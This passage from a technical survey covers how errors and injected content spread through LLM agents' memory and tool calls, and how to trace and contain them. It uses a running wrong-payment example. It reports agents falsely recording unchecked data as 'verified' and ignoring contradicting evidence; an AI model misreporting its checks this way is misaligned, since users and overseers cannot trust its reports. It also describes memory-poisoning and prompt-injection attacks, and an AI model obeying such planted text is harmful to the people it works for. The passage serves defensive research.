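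The check would have to compare the user's story with evidence from elsewhere, because more history can't solve this problem. For instance, it could ask the colleagues who share a document whether they still need it.

#### Chains that cross sessions

ShadowMem excludes memory poisoning from its threat model, so the measured gains don't cover chains like the supplier payment, where the cause lies in an earlier session. To catch those, a shadow memory would have to last as long as the agent's own notes and record where each note came from. An attacker could then try to poison the shadow memory too.

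Another approach is to work out which memory caused a suspicious action. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes rerunning the agent with one retrieved memory missing to see whether its behaviour changes. This takes one rerun per memory, each with new actions and a new evaluation, so an agent that retrieves 20 entries would need 20 reruns to check a single decision. To find combined attacks as well, the check would also have to remove entries in pairs, which adds another 190 reruns. Because it takes so many reruns, a company could use such a test for a large payment but hardly for every tool call.

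## Finding the first error and undoing its effects

Eventually, the supplier will ask why nobody has paid its invoices. The company then has to work out where the wrong account number came from, which notes and payments depended on it, and how much of the damage it can still reverse.

### Origin, decisive step and symptom

The origin of a failure is the earliest step at which the agent's state goes wrong in a way that leads to the failure. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run. The symptom is the step at which the wrong result goes out, or at which the run ends without a result. For the payment of 18,400 euros, they are:

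| Point | Step in the supplier example |
|---|---|
| Origin | Turn 1: the search brings account 4471 into the context. |
| Decisive step | Turn 2: the agent saves the number as "verified" without checking it. |
| Symptom | Turn 3: the agent pays the invoice into that account. |

Reviewers could disagree about which step was decisive. In turn 1, the agent only repeated what was on the supplier's own website. In turn 2, it claimed to have made a check that it hadn't made, and a real check could have led it to the current account, 9038. A stricter reviewer might say the agent should have looked for a date on the page in turn 1, which would make turn 1 both the origin and the decisive step. A fresh check in turn 3 would also have saved the money.

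Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, a method for finding decisive steps automatically, give a formal definition. They look for the smallest set of steps S that has some corrected version S′ for which

f(τ with S replaced by S′) = o*

Here τ is the trajectory, f gives its final output, and o* is the output the user should have received. As in the removal test for chained failures, everything earlier stays unchanged. If several single steps qualify, FALAT chooses the earliest.

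### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study that includes the "Alex Turner" run, measured these distances in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Two systems accounted for 88 of the runs. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read each full trajectory and record where the error began, how it spread and whether anyone noticed.

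In the 88 runs from these two systems, the origin was a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between origin and symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The most common origin, in 42% of all 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check. The word "verified" in the supplier note is an example. Agents kept and reused the wrong information in 74 runs.

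People had already labelled the decisive step in each of the 88 runs. The origin was that step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11. When the origin was earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption, which the agent then acted on at the labelled step.

The table shows what happened between the origin and the failure.

| Event | Runs, of 95 |
|---|---|
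| Evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory | 68 |
| An agent received this evidence but did nothing about it | 60 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| The agents responded, usually with a new plan or another attempt | 34 |
| The response removed part of the contaminated state | 4 |
| The response removed all of it | 0 |

Contradicting evidence appeared in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those runs an agent received it but didn't act on it. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence before carrying on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs.

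The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the sample was chosen. If agents had removed an error completely, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in a collection of failures. Even in this sample, agents had repaired the labelled mistake in most of the 11 runs where the origin came after the labelled step, and a different mistake then caused the failure. We can't use these results to estimate how often agents repair errors in general, because they cover only failed runs.

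Wang and colleagues also found that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error first occurred would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared.

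These are a language model's judgments about what might have happened, and nobody reran the agents to test them. The researchers report no measure of agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, the step the model identified as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, though the two need not match. The model rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records.

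The runs also differ from the supplier case. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little information about payments or emails. The 88 runs each answered a single question, so they count here as long single turns. Their evidence could stay in the context until the end, whereas the supplier's web page was gone from the context a week later. An agent may therefore have more trouble finding contradicting evidence in a chained failure.

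*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in 1,794 annotated trajectories of coding agents. According to Wang and colleagues, the first error typically came early, its symptoms appeared much later, and most failures concerned what the agent believed or knew. This is some evidence that the early origins are not peculiar to two question-answering systems. The delay is slightly surprising, because coding agents receive error messages. However, a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, which might explain part of the delay.

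### Can software find the decisive step?

Reading a long trajectory takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. The usual test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which is the source of the 88 runs above. It has 184 failed runs, each with a human label for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 126 are CaptainAgent runs ("algorithm-generated") with at most ten steps, and 58 are Magentic-One runs ("hand-crafted") with a median of about 33 steps. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

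An early error makes the search difficult because the later steps can be reasonable responses to it. FALAT tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on:

1. A model writes down how the task ought to proceed. It receives the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, which might mislead it.
2. It summarises the trajectory at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
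3. It labels how these steps relate. A later step might build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or add a new error. Steps that only pass on an error drop out, as do errors that a later step corrected.
4. For up to three remaining candidates, it judges whether a correction would have produced the right answer. It then compares the chosen step with its neighbours.

In the last stage, the model reasons about the correction without rerunning the agents. FALAT also starts with a final answer already known to be wrong, whereas the purchasing company didn't know about the error until the supplier complained.

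*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a system that turns the trajectory into a graph and checks it for ten types of failure. The table shows how often different methods found exactly the labelled step.

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reads the whole run at once | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the whole run at once | 38.8% | 18.9% |
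| AgentScope, best result | 38.1% | 25.9% |
| FALAT, best result | 46.0% | 29.1% |

A random guess would be right about 3% of the time in a run of 33 steps, so GPT-4.1 did hardly better than chance on the hand-crafted runs. FALAT's two best results came from versions using different underlying models. Separating errors from the steps that pass them on helped a little. When Rafi and colleagues removed that stage from a version running on GPT-5.4-mini, its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 37.3% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 22.2% to 18.8% (a difference of about two runs) on the hand-crafted ones.

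Some of AgentScope's apparent mistakes come from a difference in which step counts as the right answer. Bi and colleagues point out that the Who&When labels generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope chooses the step that best explains the bad outcome. With GPT-5.1, many of the steps it chose came later in the same chain, such as the step that submitted the wrong answer.

However, different definitions can't explain all of the errors. Bi and colleagues also built a test set of 303 trajectories by inserting faults that made successful runs fail, so the faulty step was known in advance. AgentScope found the exact step in 28% to 35% of these, even though the faults came from its own list of failure types. Models that read the whole run at once found it in less than 4%.

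Results from a larger set of human labels are similar. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 2,518 human-annotated trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Wang and colleagues report that the best of six leading models found the first mistake in under a third of the runs.

#### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues noticed a further problem in Who&When. Many of its Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The rejection stopped the agents, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

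A text search of all 184 trajectories, which doesn't depend on the language model's annotations, found the crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs and in none of the algorithm-generated runs. Of those 26 runs, 25 ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, human annotators attributed the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web.

The blamed agent may well have made a real mistake, but correcting it might not have saved the run, because the filter could still have stopped the run. The labeled step may therefore not meet the definition of a decisive step. This problem affects up to 43% of the hand-crafted runs, so their accuracy figures are less reliable than those for the algorithm-generated runs.

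### Replanning with the same false belief

Finding an error helps only if the repair removes it. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress and can detect when the agents are stuck in a loop. In the failed runs, it often responded with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose an employee tells it that the supplier hasn't received the 18,400 euros. The agent might conclude that the transfer failed, look up the account in its notes and send the money again. This plan responds sensibly to the complaint, but it still relies on the note "verified account 4471".

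A better repair starts where the false belief entered. In Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, the agent first writes an explicit plan. After carrying it out, it works backwards from any unmet requirement to the earliest step that the results contradict:

i* = min{i : D(τ₍<i₎, τ̂₍<i₎) ≥ T}

Here τ is the plan, τ̂ is what happened, and D measures how far the two have diverged before step i. T is the threshold at which the divergence counts as a break. The agent keeps the work before the break, redoes the rest, and accepts the new version only if it judges that version to be better. The agent judges these quantities in words, so the formula describes its aim more than a calculation it performs.

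The researchers tested the method with and without outside help. The table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task | No repair | Agent judges its own result | Agent learns exactly which requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping planning | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| General questions | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

In the shopping task, repair based on the agent's own judgment gained 5 points, while repair based on exact feedback gained 47.5. In the earlier formula r = d × f, this means the agent was good at fixing errors (f) once something had revealed them (d). The feedback described each error, such as a hotel price outside the requested range, but not how to fix it. No competing method received such detailed feedback, so the 98.3% doesn't show how much of the gain came from redoing only part of the work.

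Exact feedback helped much less with general questions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent usually failed on these questions because it had never found the evidence it needed, so the trajectory had no contradicted step where the repair could start.

### What a checkpoint can't undo

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, and sometimes of the files and programs it controls. Restoring one seems simpler than repairing individual notes, but it requires choosing the right checkpoint. Going back to before the error's origin discards good work, but any later checkpoint still contains the error.

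Suppose the company restores the purchasing agent to its state just before turn 3. The 40,500 euros from the two transfers stay in the wrong account because the checkpoint doesn't include the bank. The note "verified account 4471" remains, but the agent's record of having paid is gone. If an employee asks it to pay the invoice again, it will probably send another 18,400 euros to the same account. Going back to before turn 2 also removes the note, along with everything else the agent learned that week. Even going back to the beginning leaves the outdated page online, where the agent may find it again.

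Ordinary payment software guards against duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the bank can ignore the second copy. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent's model writes the request anew each time, so the wording may change and a key calculated from the original request may not match the new one.

Two 2026 studies, summarised by Wang and colleagues, show that this can happen in practice. *ACRFence* describes how restored agents can repeat irreversible actions, and *Safe to Resume?* reports failures in five agent frameworks, including a double payment that it demonstrates. An attacker who can trigger a restore could exploit this weakness, but an ordinary crash after a payment could also make the agent pay twice.

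Duplicates can also occur without a checkpoint. An agent may send a payment and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives. In UndoBench, a test of how well agents recover, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, adding an idempotency key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. For this to work, the program around the agent should create the key once per intended payment and keep it outside the state that a restore erases.

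The same applies to the record of what the agent has already done. If a log of payments survives the restore, the program can return the old result when the agent asks to pay again. If the log is unclear, the program can check with the bank. Neither step recovers money that has already gone to the wrong account. The company then needs a compensating action, such as asking the recipient for a refund, which the recipient may refuse.

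### Tracing what depends on a bad note

The company could remove only what came from the wrong account number instead of restoring everything. In the memory-repair experiment described earlier, correcting both the memory and the dialogue removed almost all of an error's effect, but the researchers knew exactly what to correct. To find that out, the company needs a record of which events used which information.

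Agent-BOM, the system that Li and colleagues propose in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, stores such a record as a graph. Some nodes stand for lasting parts of the system, such as tools and long-term memory. Others stand for passing events and states, such as an input, a decision or an action. Arrows connect them, with labels such as "writes to", "reads from" and "invokes". In simplified form, the supplier case would look like this:

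- Outdated page → search result → note "verified account 4471"
- Note "verified account 4471" → payment of 18,400 euros → note "payment to 4471 confirmed"
- Both notes → payment of 22,100 euros → second confirmation

An auditor can trace a wrong payment to the outdated page by following the arrows backwards. By following them forwards from the first note, the auditor can then find everything that needs repair, which is two payments to recover and two confirmations to delete or correct. The auditor could not identify these from time order alone, because the agent may have done hundreds of unrelated things in the same week.

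Agent-BOM turns this into rules with four parts:

R = ⟨v, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

The audit starts at a suspicious node or arrow v, traces one path back to its source and another forward to its effects, and then checks the conditions C. In one test, an attacker disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. The agent later retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The audit traced the deletion back to the memory entry, and a separate check of the memory write traced that entry to the attacker's input.

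The evaluation used four attack scenarios staged on OpenClaw with GPT-5. It shows that the graph can represent such chains, but not how often an audit would find one in a busy office. The graph is also only as complete as the logs. If the program doesn't record memory reads, for instance, the graph is missing a link between the note and the payment.

The audit's rules can miss accidents that the graph can still trace. The rule for memory poisoning checks for text from an untrusted or invalid source, but the outdated page is on the supplier's real website, so the audit would probably not flag the note on its own. Once the supplier has complained, however, someone can use the graph to trace the error back from the payment, as they would with an attack.

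An arrow from a note to a decision may show only that the note was in the agent's context, and the agent might have decided the same without it. If the agent retrieved 20 notes before a payment, tracing backwards from the payment gives 20 possible causes. Tracing forwards from a bad note can mark harmless work as contaminated just because the note was in the context. After tracing, the company could rerun only the doubtful decisions with the note corrected, using a test version of the payment tool so that no money moves.

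## Limiting what retrieved and remembered text can cause

Tracing an error begins after the money has gone, but a company can also decide in advance which actions retrieved or remembered text may influence. For instance, its payment tool could reject any account number that came from an open web search. That rule would stop the supplier payment even if nobody noticed that the page was outdated or fake.

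A filter has to recognise an attack, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a published filter often get past it. Rewording a page may fool a filter, but it doesn't change where the page came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore argues for classifying data by source instead of inspecting its content. This approach depends on correct source records and sensible rules, but a company can check both before an attack.

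### Following data from its source

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, label each value for confidentiality (how secret it is) and integrity (how far its source can be trusted). In a simplified version, c is 1 for secret data and 0 for public data, while t is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. The program then does three things:

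1. It labels each value on arrival. An employee's request is trusted, and a page from the open web is not.
2. It carries the labels along. A value that depends on several others gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them: c = max(c₁, c₂, …) and t = min(t₁, t₂, …).
3. It checks every tool call. Each tool has a maximum secrecy and a minimum trust for its inputs, and the call goes ahead only if c ≤ c_max and t ≥ t_min.

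A summary of an untrusted email is untrusted too, however carefully a model wrote it. An action also inherits the trust labels of the data used to decide whether to take it. If an agent pays only when a web page confirms that an account is current, the payment depends on that page, even if the account number came from elsewhere.

The table applies this to the supplier example. The payment tool requires a trusted account number, and all web search results are untrusted.

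| Turn | Event | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search returns a page with account 4471. | The program labels the number untrusted. |
| 2 | The agent saves "verified account 4471". | The note inherits the label, and the word "verified" makes no difference. |
| 3 | An employee asks the agent to pay 18,400 euros. | The program restores the note's label and refuses the payment. |

If a clerk overrode the refusal, the note "payment to 4471 confirmed" would also be labeled untrusted, because a tool's result inherits the labels of its inputs. In the original chain, the bank's confirmation made the account look verified. Lin and colleagues describe a system, TMA-NM, that treats a trusted tool's repetition of untrusted text as one way such text can gain unwarranted authority.

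The outdated page and the planted page have the same result so far, but that changes if the company decides to trust the supplier's own website, which seems reasonable. The program still refuses the account number from the stranger's planted page, but it accepts the one from the supplier's outdated page and pays the wrong account. Labels record where data came from, so they don't catch a trusted source's mistakes. The company could accept account numbers only from its own supplier records, but then a mistake in those records would get through.

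An employee can also remove a label by accident. SPA treats everything in the user's request as trusted. If the employee in turn 2 writes "save 4471 as the supplier's account", the number becomes trusted, even though she copied it from the agent's reply. Both versions of the chain would then work again, unless the program detected that the same number had appeared earlier in untrusted text.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

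Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks that can run before a plan starts, explains the original design:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads untrusted text.
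- A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an amount or an account number.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
- Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function that checks these tags.

Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to pay an invoice that contains a hidden command to email a file to a stranger. The command can't add an email to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. At most, it can change a value that the quarantined model returns. But the fake supplier page contains a false number rather than a command, so separating the two models doesn't help, and only the payment tool's policy can stop the number from reaching the bank.

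Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, where attack instructions appear in tool results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, though the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.5%. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system.

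A competitor's rerun of CaMeL may understate its performance. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL's developers had to add it for their own tests. Any rerun's score will depend on how well the testers added this information.

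The policies also prevent a lot of ordinary work. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halved CaMeL's task success in AgentDojo's banking environment, and the supplier example needs these checks. Their agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also took significantly longer than defences based on prompts or filters, and its programs are typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

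Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. The first is that CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If a secret makes the program skip the step that would have changed a variable, the variable stays labelled public even though its value now reveals the secret. The second gap is in the loop that retries after a policy blocks a program. Each attempt reveals one bit, whether the policy blocked it, and enough attempts could reveal a whole secret.

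Both gaps concern leaks, so they wouldn't affect the supplier payment. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their own language tracks labels correctly, except for what a program reveals by failing to finish. The proof can't cover whether a company has labelled its sources correctly.

### Labels have to survive in memory

The check in turn 3 works only if the note still has its label a week later. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested what happens when the label is lost. In one session, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document that contained planted text, and saved the summary. In the next session, it retrieved only the summary and proposed sending an email that the planted text had prompted.

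One defence they tested cryptographically signed every memory entry, which prevents forgery. The email still went out because the signature was valid and nothing connected the summary to the vendor's document. In the supplier case, a signature would prove that the purchasing agent wrote "verified account 4471", but not that the account had been verified.

MemLineage records which earlier entries, or parents, were in the context when the agent wrote a new one. It also estimates how strongly each parent p influenced the new entry c, as a weight w between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. The new entry gets the worst level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

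trust(c) = max{trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

An untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as the weight at each one is above the threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou simulated a case in which the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. With τ = 0.30, the label survives the fourth rewrite, where the weight is 0.31, but not the fifth, where it is 0.22. MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if no parent's weight is above the threshold, so underestimating a weight can remove the label. Developers can reverse this default, but they will then get more false alarms.

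In a test with gpt-5.3-codex, an OpenAI model, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

SPA plans each request in a restricted language that makes every dependency explicit, so it doesn't have to estimate influence. It then stores each result with its label. The planning model receives only a description of a stored result, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice", and the program fetches the value and its label when it carries out the plan.

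To test this, Girrens and Wang converted AgentDojo's tasks into series of two to five requests. Without label checks, SPA completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 65.9% when the planning model could also read the stored values. Hiding remembered text from the planner therefore lowered task success only slightly. Adding label checks lowered it much more, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

The tests are weak evidence of how much security the labels add, because planning before reading had already stopped almost every attack. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without label checks and 0.2% with them. One passage in the paper says the checks lowered attack success on single requests by 25 to 35 percentage points, but the results table gives a starting rate of only 0.4%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed memory poisoning. They used one small model, gpt-5.4-nano,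 and other models may complete more or fewer tasks.

### When everything becomes untrusted

On single requests, SPA's label checks stopped about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. Much legitimate work involves doing this. For example, paying a new supplier requires an account number from outside the company.

The problem gets worse when labels spread to data that the untrusted source never influenced. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's notes are untrusted and that it reads 20 randomly chosen notes before writing a new one. The chance that at least one of them is untrusted is

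1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Under the cautious rule, the new note is also untrusted. Later notes draw on it, so the share of untrusted notes keeps growing until the label hardly distinguishes one note from another.

Summaries that cover fewer turns should slow the spread of untrusted labels. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a source unreadable when the source is deleted. Deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns. An untrusted label follows the same dependencies, so it would probably spread similarly.

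Sightline instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In its tests, this removed more label creep than most competing methods and let no attack call past the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that measure how much information an output carries about a source, and looser rules for signed documents. How finely to divide a model's context for labelling remains an open problem. Developers also have to label every tool. *APPA* (2026) tries to make this easier by accepting tools with incomplete labels and tracking the sources that are still unresolved.

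Another way to save useful work is to set rules for each argument of a tool call. In MemLineage, the recipient of a payment can come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside note, though the note may stay in the context. If the agent proposes an unauthorised account and a trusted bill lists a different one, the program substitutes the account from the bill and tries again.

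Ouyang and Hou tried this on six banking cases from AgentDojo. Substitution completed five tasks, simple refusal completed four, and both stopped every attack. Six cases are too few to show which is better, and the trusted bills came from the benchmark's correct answers. In the supplier example, the program could replace 4471 with 9038 only if the company already had a reliable record of 9038, which would have made the search unnecessary.

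### Rules for writing and using notes

Rules for memory can stop a failure earlier, when the agent writes or retrieves the note. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), each memory entry should include its source type, date, writer, supporting evidence, any changes to the text and a confidence level. The memory should also keep direct observations apart from inferences.

Under such a rule, whether the page was outdated or planted, the agent could write "verified" only if it had a record of a check. A note marked as unchecked is only a warning, so the payment tool should also reject unchecked numbers. Some evidence suggests that the wording of notes matters. Lin and colleagues cite a study called PASB in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

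A note's expiry date has to be based on the age of its source. The note about account 4471 was a week old when the agent used it, so a 30-day limit on notes would have changed nothing. Applying the limit to the source page, and counting undated pages as expired, would have prevented the accident, but it would not stop a fake page with a recent date. An old policy may still matter for an audit of past decisions, so the program should restrict the use of expired notes before it deletes them.

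A memory may also hold conflicting notes, such as one with account 4471 and another with 9038. The agent should set both aside until someone confirms which is right. If it trusted the newer one, an attacker would only have to add a note after the genuine one. Attackers could still plant false numbers to delay genuine payments, but a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one. Lin and colleagues describe a system, MemGov, that checks retrieved entries against each other and returns either a compatible set or a record of the conflict. In the supplier example, such a check would have found no conflict because the agent saved only one number.

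Some designs keep remembered facts apart from instructions. *AgentKernel* (2026) marks everything retrieved from memory as data and claims that the agent then can't treat it as instructions. The experiments with role tags described earlier give reason to doubt this, because the model still reads the mark and the memory in one context. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) studied attacks in which stored policies change which tools an agent uses and in what order. Separating memory by role reduced these attacks but didn't eliminate them.

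Even a perfect separation wouldn't prevent the supplier payment, because the account number is a fact and the agent uses it as one. Screening the content of notes has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues report a study in which plain false statements got past the screening. Giving less weight to untrusted sources improved accuracy in that study, but it could also exclude correct information.

### Keeping the evidence with the note

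A source record is useful only if agents consult it. Lee and colleagues tested this with WikiTrace, a memory system in which each short lesson links to an explanation of why a past run succeeded or failed, and that explanation links to the full record of the run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is prompted to open the linked records when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks details, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

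| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Failures on tasks normally solved without memory | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from the reruns without memory. In the failure analysis described earlier, the judge model attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had only the lessons and 13 when it also had the linked evidence. The evidence added 17% to the cost of a task.

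The gain of 3.2 points over lessons alone is small compared with the variation between trials, but WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight test sets. It also came first on three test sets with a different model, GLM-5.3-flash.

Some of the gain may come from the prompt. In the three text-based games, the agent did better than the lessons-only version even in runs where it never opened a linked record. It reported using fewer lessons in those runs, perhaps because the prompt included warnings about when not to rely on them. Giving the lessons-only agent similar warnings could show how much the records themselves contribute.

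The linked evidence helped most after something had visibly gone wrong. When an agent opened a record because of a problem, it beat the lessons-only version by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when no problem had prompted it to look. In the earlier formula r = d × f, linked evidence therefore seems to help more with fixing an error (f) than with discovering it (d).

In the supplier example, nothing visibly goes wrong before the payment, so the agent has little reason to open the source. If it did, it would find that the page has no date and that nobody had checked the account number. But the page would still list account 4471, whether that number was outdated or planted. Linking a note to its source can help the agent detect that the note misrepresents the source, but it doesn't show whether the source is correct.

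### Limits on permissions

Permission limits act on the last link, between the note and the tool. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is about leaks, so it doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account, which needs no private data to leave the company. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted input
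- using sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside

A company could follow this rule in every session and still lose the money, because the agent searches the web in the first session and makes the payment in the second without opening a web page. The rule prevents the loss only if a remembered note counts as untrusted input whenever its source was untrusted. The agent then has all three abilities in the second session and needs supervision, whether the note came from the outdated page or the planted one.

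A simpler limit is to split the work between two agents, which requires no labels. One can search the web but can't pay anyone. The other can pay only into accounts on a list that employees maintain, and it can't read the first agent's notes. Neither version of the chain can then reach the payment tool through memory. Regular suppliers still get paid automatically, but an employee has to add each new account and could copy the wrong number from a web page.

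The agent can also recheck the facts just before an action it can't undo. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures and concluded, again relying on a language model's judgement, that four controls together would have addressed most of them. These were rechecking beliefs against the outside world, using independent judges, keeping source records for stored facts, and fixing requirements at the start of the task.

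In the supplier example, it matters where the agent checks the account number. Repeating the search would probably bring up the same page, and opening the saved link certainly would, so either check would seem to confirm account 4471. The supplier's current payment page would show 9038, provided the agent reached it through an address the company already knew. Phoning the supplier would also work if the phone number came from the contract rather than the original page.

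### Asking a person

A person asked to confirm a payment can stop it at the last moment, but only if they have information that the agent lacks. A clerk who sees only "Pay 18,400 euros to verified account 4471?" has no reason to object, but adding "account number from an undated web page, never used before" would give them a reason to phone the supplier. The added wording would help with both versions of the chain.

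The number of requests also matters. In the six banking cases, one version of MemLineage removed the untrusted text after each refusal and let the agent try again. It refused an average of 5.17 calls per case, because the agent often repeated the same request. The version that substituted trusted values refused an average of 0.33. If every refusal became a question for a clerk, the clerk would get about five questions per task with the first version and about one every three tasks with the second. With SPA, more than half of the single requests would have stopped for approval.

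People who receive many requests, nearly all of them legitimate, may start to approve them without reading them. A high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, because most of the requests deserve approval. To find out, a company could mix in test requests with known faults and count how many its staff approve. It could also work out how much time staff have for each request. A clerk with an hour a day for approvals can spend twelve minutes on each of five requests, but only 36 seconds on each of a hundred, which isn't long enough to phone a supplier.
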